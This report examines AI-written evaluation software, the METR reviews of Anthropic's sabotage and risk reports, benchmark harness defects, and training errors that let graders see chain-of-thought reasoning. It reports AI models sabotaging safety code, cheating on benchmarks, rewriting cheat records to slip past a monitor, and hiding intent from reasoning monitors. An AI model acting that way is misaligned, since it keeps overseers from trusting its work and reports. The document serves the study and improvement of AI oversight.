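The sabotage report has a similar limit. It covered eight ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of future models, so it included some downstream effects that a single-system assessment would miss. But Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk from a model's autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. A test harness that skips a tenth of its tests without reporting it would be outside the report's subject unless it was part of how a model's actions led to such an outcome.

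A rule based on what the model edits would fit the problem better. For example, a company could rerun an older model after every change to its evaluation software and compare the new score with the earlier one. If Opus 4.5 scored four points lower, the change to the software would probably be the cause. This check would miss faults that appear only with the newer model, such as a length limit that cuts off its longer answers. It would also take time, which Anthropic's staff were short of.

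### The circularity objection

Anthropic's second reason for confidence was that its alignment assessment, the set of tests for misaligned behaviour, found no dangerous goals. If Opus 4.6 repaired some of the software used in that assessment, the result depends partly on the work of the model being tested. Anthropic's disclosure refers to infrastructure for measuring capabilities, so the alignment tests may have been unaffected, but the passage is too short to tell.

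A hypothetical calculation shows how much the dependence could matter. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models trained in a certain way have dangerous goals, and an assessment catches 80% of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 960 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%.

If dangerous models tamper with the test software and reduce the catch rate to 40%, 980 models pass and 30 of them, or about 3%, are dangerous. If the tampering defeats the assessment completely, all 1,000 models pass and 5% are dangerous, the same share as estimated before testing.

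Tampering can therefore make a clean result worthless, but a clean result never gives people more reason to worry than they had before testing. A bug that halved the catch rate would affect the numbers the same way whether it was accidental or deliberate.

Much then depends on Anthropic's other reason, its belief that its training methods are unlikely to produce dangerous goals. This belief rests partly on the good behaviour of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic considered similar to Opus 4.6 in training and capabilities, and does not rest directly on the software that Opus 4.6 repaired. METR thought the changes between the two models might be large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

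Training can also lead a model to sabotage code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a model trained on reward hacking, or cheating to earn a high score, deliberately weakened the code it wrote for safety research 12% of the time.

METR's main disagreement with the sabotage report concerned the alignment assessment. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from this assessment. METR rated the claim "Uncertain", because the model might recognise that a test was artificial and behave well for that reason. METR also knew of some misbehaviour, none of it severe, that the assessment had missed. In METR's own tests of how long a task the models could complete, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, although METR used different infrastructure for the two models and did not check them for cheating in exactly the same way.

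The review process also uncovered a problem in one of Anthropic's evaluations. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting a monitor's attention, and Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. The company later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. METR did not give the cause, so the problem can't be attributed to AI-written code, but it does show that errors in evaluations of this model reached publication.

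### Evidence from outside the repaired software

The most direct answer to the circularity objection is to have another organisation run the tests with its own software, because a bug in Anthropic's harness cannot change those results. Outside groups that tested Opus 4.6 included the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Andon Labs found that the model behaved deceptively in a simulated vending business, though the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game.

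However, outside evaluators sometimes rely on the developer's evidence. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026), published that September, is based mainly on information from Anthropic about that later model, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few of its own tests over 10 business days. If Anthropic's software had computed some of the 212 scores wrongly, METR's analysis could have been wrong too.

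METR is fairly independent financially. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR had less editorial independence during the Opus 4.6 review, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic used its editorial rights to have METR rephrase one minor point, which did not affect any major conclusion.

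Another reply is that Anthropic has separate internal review. A team called Alignment Stress Testing critiques the reports of the teams that evaluate new models, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy make the final decision. This can catch poor reasoning, but a team reading a report may be unable to tell that the harness computed a number in it incorrectly, so someone has to review the code as well. METR recommended that Anthropic test its review processes by trying to get bad changes past them, including in the step where engineers approve each other's code.

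METR's review includes an example of a good check. Anthropic used an automated scan to find training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic knew this, and people did a basic check that the missing tasks were no more worrying than the rest. As a result, METR lowered the severity of its concern. The hiring company in the earlier example never compared its applications with its logs in this way.

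METR still wanted Anthropic to use several different language models for such scans, along with human review, because models from one family might share a blind spot or cooperate with each other. Some of Anthropic's tests already used a different but closely related model as the grader. For example, Opus 4.5 did most of the grading when Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself.

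The remaining reply is that Anthropic monitors what its models do in real work. METR put the coverage of Claude Code monitoring at 10% and recommended bringing it closer to 100%. If the monitored sessions are a random tenth of the total, the chance of covering at least one of *n* bad sessions is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. For 20 bad sessions the chance is 88%, so partial monitoring would probably reveal a model that sabotaged work repeatedly, provided that the monitor detected the sabotage in the sessions it covered. The chance of covering the session with a single mistaken edit to a scoring script is 10%.

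METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence does not depend on Anthropic's test software, but it was not available when the company decided to release the model. Public use is also much more likely to reveal dramatic misbehaviour than a wrong number in an evaluation.

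### Anthropic's later reports

METR was more critical of the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the same model. In that report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low, based partly on an internal survey. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report, but accepted it because of evidence from after the release, including its own evaluations.

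Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered February to July. A blog post on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative, as they nearly had for Opus 4.6.

The August report also revealed that Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous content. The gap led the company to reconsider its earlier risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Because the cause is not known, the gap is not evidence about AI-written code, but it is a real case of a company believing a safeguard was working when it was not fully in place.

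Anthropic had meanwhile come to rely on Claude for much more than evaluation software. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This made the practice disclosed in February look less like a hurried exception.

Outside reviews of the August report varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. METR's separate investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much more thorough. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's earlier pilot study of whether the AI agents that Anthropic,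 Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could operate outside their developers' control.

### The acceleration threshold

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

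Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

The pace matters because Anthropic's policy now includes it in the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet that threshold. One requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is even more demanding than AI R&D-4. The other requires the company to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to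 bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic may have reached this threshold before it realised. In August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

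Anthropic described the threshold in documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November, it added that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gave Anthropic's uncertain judgement that this model had not met the threshold. The 10 November statement is compatible with that judgement because it concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

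A threshold based on the pace of research covers downstream effects better than AI R&D-4 did. Thousands of small coding tasks that together double the speed of research would meet it, even if no single task looks dangerous and no model can replace a researcher. But a company could let AI write all its evaluation software without speeding up research enough to reach the threshold.

The measurement may also be circular. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's public estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If Claude wrote or repaired some of the software that produced those scores, the company is using Claude's own work to measure its dependence on AI. A bug in that software that lowered the newest models' scores would make the acceleration look smaller.

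Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much research labour would have to increase for the pace of progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each contributed half of the old pace and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding software improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Because ideas become harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, but stresses that it is very uncertain. Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

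These figures are relevant to Anthropic's warning about code that teams do not fully understand. If a team of fixed size does ten times as much work, and people still read code at the old speed, each piece of work can get only a tenth of the human attention. The team can have AI do more of the reviewing, but it then needs another way to check whether the reviews are good. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in a passage of its filing that Zinner quotes, warning that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes".

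Besides its central logs of AI-development work, the company plans systematic alignment assessments and risk reports that outsiders review. In November, it was still evaluating what it meant to have met the threshold.

### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and addresses AI that a company uses internally. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months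 or on another reasonable schedule. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

Internal use deserves this attention because a model may be less constrained inside a company than outside it. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, for example, the models under test had fewer safeguards than the company's released products.

SB 53 would cover Opus 4.6's repairs to its own evaluations if Anthropic judged that they could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic believed that the repairs posed no significant risk, and an ordinary scoring bug would rarely seem to come close to meeting the law's definition. Such a bug might still cause the company to underestimate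 a model's ability to help make a weapon, and the summary it sends to the state would then repeat the underestimate.

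## Errors in the software that scores AI models

Anthropic did not describe the faults that Claude Opus 4.6 repaired in its evaluation software, but researchers have published detailed audits of other test software. They found errors that moved scores by ten, thirty and in one case a hundred percentage points, usually without an error message. The audits show how far a small fault can move a score, but they don't show that AI caused the faults, because people wrote much of the faulty software and the authorship of the rest is unknown.

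### The parts of an evaluation harness

τ-bench is a public benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks with a method of scoring them. It tests AI agents that serve the customers of a shop or an airline. Its harness has four parts:

- The tasks, each of which sets a goal and defines success. Example: change a passenger's flight if the ticket rules allow it.
- The environment in which the agent works, including its files, tools and time limit. Example: a database of bookings.
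- The simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and writes the customer's messages.
- The scoring rule, or grader, which decides whether the agent succeeded. τ-bench's rule compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's replies for certain required text, as Chen (2026) explains in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*.

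The scoring rule checks the database because an agent may be wrong about what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may contain no reservation.

A defect in any of the four parts can change the score while the harness appears to work normally. Somebody will investigate a crash, but a harness that marks a wrong answer as right still produces a plausible percentage.

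Some of τ-bench's tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the scoring software counts the task as a success if the database stays the same. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on the language model GPT-4o had passed 35%.

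A benchmark's environment can break after its release. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. As a result, the section understated the performance of the best open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

The simulated customer used in a test also affects the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations also understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

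A single false assumption can make a scoring rule wrong. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation harnesses, describes an error in how the harness LM Eval scored BBQ, a test of social bias. The code assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" were always in certain positions, but in BBQ they weren't, so the harness misclassified more than 8,000 items without any warning. The study also found that only 22.8% of harnesses support estimates of uncertainty, so most users can't tell a real difference between two models from a quirk of the software.

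### How common the defects are

The 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues prompted much of the later work. They turned known problems into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. In one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any work.

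*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to check benchmarks, because checking them by hand is slow. For each task, the agent read the instructions, the environment and the scoring method, and looked for contradictions. It checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported that 25.7% of the tasks had a major flaw, defined as one that makes the task unsolvable.

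The rate was lowest for mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest for safety and alignment, at 42.2%. This is a concern for risk tiers, which depend more on safety tests than on mathematics tests. The rates probably differ because a mathematics question usually has one answer that a simple program can check, while a safety test may need a language model to judge a long reply. About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks were in the scoring.

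An AI auditor estimated these rates. People reviewed 56 of its major findings and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. Those findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the auditor's accuracy on the safety tests may differ.

### A scoring rule that altered the database

Chen's October 2026 study tests the scoring software itself. It includes the clearest example of a single defect changing one set of scores.

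τ-bench's scoring function works out the correct final database by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions in it. It then returns its result without restoring the agent's final database. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which uses the first result and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness scored each run separately after it had ended. By then the database held the correct solution, so the harness was comparing that solution with itself, and an agent that did nothing except say goodbye would pass the database check.

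Chen had recorded every action in 4,320 runs by four agents. Replaying those actions on a clean database lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Faulty score | Corrected score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

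The defect also distorted the comparison between agents, because an agent that performed worse could receive more false passes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third after the correction. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was too small to mean anything, but its corrected score is clearly lower than Qwen3.7-Plus's.

Chen then used fault injection, which means deliberately putting defects into working software to see whether the checks catch them. The planted faults fell into seven classes. For example, one faulty scoring function passed every run, another ignored the database, and a third gave different verdicts depending on the order in which it scored the runs. Chen made 21 variants and tried each in three settings: τ-bench's shop, its airline and a small artificial domain. Of the 63 combinations, 57 measurably changed how the scoring function behaved.

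The scoring rule could not detect any of these faults, because it defines success and nothing in the benchmark tests it. Chen added eight checks, which detected 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarms on the repaired function. Some checks are very simple, such as scoring the same run twice and requiring the same verdict, or confirming that an agent that does nothing fails. The checks missed one variant, a function that hid its own errors, in all three settings. The relevant check could run only if an error was visible, so it recorded the case as "not applicable".

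Chen invented all 57 planted faults, so catching 54 of them does not show how often the checks would catch unknown faults. The checks also could not be used on a second benchmark, because an outside program could not reconstruct the correct final state from that benchmark's records.

### Terminal-Bench before and after repairs

Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Anthropic used to compare Opus 4.6 with other models, was better prepared than most benchmarks. People and language models reviewed its tasks before release and tried to cheat on them. Even so, *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair.

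In 16 of the 28 tasks, the scoring didn't match the instructions. One task failed any agent that changed a single byte of a database file, although the instructions didn't include this rule. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as the version of a software package. In 8, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight. Some tasks had more than one problem.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions of the test. Scores changed by up to 12 points and ranks by up to three places, but the overall order stayed nearly the same (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). One reason is that all 19 agents had taken the same faulty test, and 61 of its tasks were left unchanged. Another is that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs mostly helped agents that were already near the top. The two weakest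 agents scored slightly lower than before.

A stable ranking helps a customer choose between agents, but it is much less reassuring for a safety threshold, which compares a model's score with a fixed number. If the threshold is 70% and repairs to the scoring software raise a model's score from 62% to 74%, the model crosses the threshold even if its rank stays the same.

Time limits can have a similar effect. More than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program, Codex, than with another, Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. The slower agent could do much of the work with more time, and a criminal using it to plan a cyberattack might be willing to wait.

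### Credit without the ability

Other defects let agents earn points without the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 traces (records of what an agent did during a test) from 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to judge whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent took it, and whether the agent received credit as a result. A trace could also count if the scoring software gave undeserved credit even though the agent took no shortcut.

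The share of traces with such a problem ranged from 0% to 67%, depending on the benchmark. The worst was Frontier Science, which accounted for 331 of the 431 problem traces. Agents there often found the paper that a question came from and copied its solution. Shao and colleagues picked some groups of traces because they looked suspicious, so the overall share of 18% is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

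On 53 traces from Frontier Science that people had labelled, 29 of the judge's 31 reports of copying were right, but it missed 9 other cases.

In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the score with and without the shortcut. The difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest was on WildClawBench, which gave full marks to an empty submission. In a separate test of running speed, an agent stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed part, which used the same inputs. The code looked like ordinary optimisation, so a reviewer who didn't know how the timing worked would probably have approved it.

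### What an error does to a safety threshold

All four agents scored above 80% in Chen's faulty scores and below 80% after the correction. If a company had used the faulty scores to make a safety decision with a threshold of 80%, the error could have been dangerous, depending on what the threshold was for.

If an ability becomes dangerous at a score of 80%, the company adds safeguards to four agents that don't need them. This wastes money and may delay a useful product, but it doesn't hide any danger. If an agent instead needs 80% to show that it reliably follows the company's rules, the company releases four agents that should have failed. Overstating scores is therefore usually safer than understating them when testing for dangerous abilities, but it is a bad mistake when testing for good behaviour.

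CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, had the safer kind of error, one that overstates performance. For one type of attack, the harness searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised scores by 32.5 points.

Understating a dangerous ability is worse. Suppose a test of hacking ability has 46 tasks, and a score of 50% triggers strict safeguards. If 13 tasks are broken, as in the Chrome section of OSWorld, and nobody can pass them, a model that can solve 60% of working tasks will solve about 20 of the remaining 33. It will score 20 out of 46, or 43%, and the company will conclude that the model is below the threshold.

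More generally, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken, a model has to solve *T* / (1 − *b*) of the working tasks to reach a threshold *T*. Here that is 0.50 / (33/46), or about 70%. If the company had set the threshold at 75%, no model could have reached it, because a perfect model would score only 72%. This assumes that the broken tasks are neither easier nor harder than the others.

People are also less likely to notice this kind of error. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. On a test of dangerous abilities, however, constant failure is the result people hope for, so they may not think to check the task.

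Strong models can expose such errors, as Princeton University found with CORE-Bench, a less sensitive test. The benchmark measures whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to the university's *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a new scaffold, especially after people corrected a few grading errors by hand, and the university declared the benchmark solved. Anyone who had relied on the earlier score would have badly underestimated the model.

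### Who wrote the faulty code

The audits sort defects by type and severity but do not record whether a person or an AI wrote each faulty line. When they explain the causes, they mostly cite people or circumstances. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that experts who write tasks forget to state what seems obvious to them. In one of their examples, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation, but the scoring script searched for the drugs' names. In OSWorld, defects arose because websites used in the tasks changed.

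Chen's case is less clear. The problem was half in τ-bench and half in Chen's own harness. Chen used language models to help write the analysis code, but describes the fault as a failure to make two pieces of software work together and does not attribute it to AI.

The closest example to the practice that Anthropic disclosed is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study in which AI built most of the test software. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the evaluation pipeline and was also one of the six models tested. As precautions, Gringras registered the study's plan in advance, scored answers automatically without revealing which model had written them, and ran every model through the same code. The main finding also held when Gringras left out Opus 4.6.

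None of this showed that Opus 4.6 had favoured itself. But Gringras warns that subtler bias could remain, and asks an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

The study also shows that a routine programming choice can substantially affect the results. Gringras found that measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points when the same questions were asked in multiple-choice rather than open-ended form, with the scoring method suited to each. Detecting refusals by searching for keywords, instead of asking a language model to judge, would have changed the conclusion in four out of five cases. A coding assistant or a hurried programmer asked to "count the refusals" might well use keywords, and the code would run without errors.

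### AI agents that find and repair defects

AI tools can also improve evaluation software. Tu and colleagues had five models audit 50 complex biology tasks. The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost less than $15. Together, the models identified 20 of the 24 problems that experts had independently corrected in these tasks, and the best single model found 13. All five models also detected that one reference solution left out two samples the instructions never said to remove, which the experts had not flagged.

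In another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, the models found 12 defects that its authors then confirmed. Nine subject experts had helped check that benchmark before its release. Keeping AI away from evaluation software would therefore remove an easy way to find mistakes as well as a possible source of them.

The tools still need supervision. Buchanan and colleagues compared their AI auditor's reports with the final repairs to Terminal-Bench. They found that 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were repaired, and that it had flagged 71.4% of the repaired tasks. These figures may overstate the auditor's accuracy, because it had helped decide what to repair. In a fairer test, people checked all 34 tasks in a sample from another collection. The auditor was right about 12 of the 14 tasks it flagged, but it missed a wrong reference answer and two bugs in scoring code that many tasks shared. Shared bugs are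 the most damaging to miss because a single one can affect every score.

A model also has a conflict of interest when it audits a test that it will later take. Buchanan and colleagues tried Claude Code running Opus 4.6 as an auditor, and the same combination rose three places after the repairs. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Codex running GPT-5.4 largely agreed with Claude Code's verdicts, even though Codex gained less from the repairs than the general trend would predict. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also had to approve any changes the auditors proposed. They published the changes, so anyone can inspect them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the repairs that Opus 4.6 made to its own tests.

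## Training errors that exposed models' reasoning to graders

Developers also use graders while they train a model, and a fault in that software can change the model itself. At Anthropic and OpenAI, faults let graders read the model's reasoning, which both companies advise against. The faults affected several models before either company disclosed them.

### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

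A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. People and monitoring software read it for signs of cheating or harmful plans. In one experiment, an agent had to make a program pass all its tests while a monitor read the agent's reasoning, actions and final output. OpenAI found that the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. The monitor was needed because the agent discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all of its training tasks.

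Models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt (called an episode) a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The reward puts no direct pressure on the reasoning if the grader sees only the answer, but when the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can get a higher reward by writing reasoning that appeals to the grader.

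Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so an honest attempt earns 0 points. Cheating earns 10 points, or 5 if the grader reads a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning. Training will favour cheating without writing down the plan, and a monitor that searches the reasoning for such plans will find fewer of them even if the model cheats as often as before.

OpenAI's researchers found that this kind of training can improve performance for a while, but leaves some misbehaviour in place and can cause a model to hide its intent. They advised against applying "strong optimization pressure" to the chains of thought of the most capable models, advice that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

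Models can hide cheating much more easily when they get repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, rewrote records of cheating to make a monitor less likely to notice. With one attempt per record, it never got the detection rate below the level at which Anthropic would have treated the cheating as a severe issue. It succeeded for about 40% of the cheats when it could see the monitor's reasoning and had up to ten rounds of five versions each. Anthropic considered this second condition unrealistically hard on the monitor, because the company does not train its models against the monitor. Accidental training on reasoning gives a model less feedback than the second condition did, but over many more rounds.

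### The errors at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Two months later, the system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and all involved a simulated user who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse.

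Anthropic disclosed a much larger error on 7 April 2026, in its risk update on Mythos Preview. In about 8% of that model's training episodes, the code that computed the reward had access to the model's reasoning. Some of this code used preference models, which score another model's output. The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it was still present when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, affecting 7.8% of episodes.

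Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. If the share was similar in Opus 4.6, the exposure was at least 800 times as large as that model's system card had indicated.

When Anthropic described the larger error, it did not say when or how it found the error, what caused it, or what it changed afterwards. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, so the error began at least two months before the disclosure. Anthropic was still correcting the model's system card on 6 March, but those corrections concerned benchmark scores. METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 during the same weeks but did not mention either error.

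The effect on the models is uncertain. Anthropic thought it plausible that the larger error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. Results from SHADE-Arena, the test that gives a model a secret side task, contain hints of such a change. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly 0% for earlier models.

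This is what one would expect if training had taught the models to leave things out, but it does not show that the error was responsible. Anthropic also trains new models on reasoning written by older ones, and suggested this as one possible reason for the change in Opus 4.6. The SHADE-Arena results for that model also had the methodological problems that Anthropic later described to METR. To isolate the error's effect, Anthropic would have to repeat the training without the error.

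Anthropic also tested whether the wording of the model's reasoning contained a hidden code that helped it solve problems. The company trained two copies of Opus 4.6's base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, using the original reasoning for one and a paraphrase for the other. The copies performed about equally well, so the original wording probably did not contain such a code. However, the test cannot detect omissions, because any awkward thought left out of the original reasoning would also be missing from the paraphrase.

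The error was probably harmless when the grader was a script that compared a spreadsheet's total with the correct answer, because such a script doesn't use the reasoning. But a preference model might well give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning admits to taking a shortcut. Anthropic did not say how many of the exposed episodes used each kind of grader.

A better defence is that Anthropic did not depend heavily on its models disclosing their reasoning. Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful attempts in general. It relies on the weaker claim that a model will usually have to write down its reasoning when it needs a long series of steps to work something out. Training that discourages a model from mentioning a passing thought does little to weaken this claim. Even so, Anthropic wrote that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation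 and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### How easily Anthropic could have found the error

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, thinks the error was easy to avoid. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the smaller error in Opus 4.6. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, though apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

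Redwood Research suggests that somebody could have inspected the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. With 8% of episodes exposed, about 8 of the 100 would show the fault, and the chance that none would is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. A sample of 36 would have a 95% chance of including at least one exposed episode. The smaller error affected 0.01% of episodes, so an inspector would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

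An automatic check could cover that many by changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and computing the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader is probably reading the reasoning.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It speculates that the error arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could make it, and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. An inspector would also have needed to know that exposed reasoning was an error, since the training code would otherwise look normal.

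Anthropic's existing checks targeted other problems. Before training, the company screened tasks for opportunities to cheat and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During training, it monitored the model's behavior. A task could pass the screening, and the model could behave well in it, even if the grader received text it should not have received.

Redwood Research did not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because preserving readable reasoning was not one of the company's top priorities. It thought other features of Anthropic's training probably did more to make its models' reasoning less open. For example, the models sometimes think in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see. Redwood's main worry was that the same carelessness could later damage a measurement the company does rely on.

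### The error at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, and noted that those models readily described their plans to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake, which outside specialists who followed the subject closely had not been able to detect.

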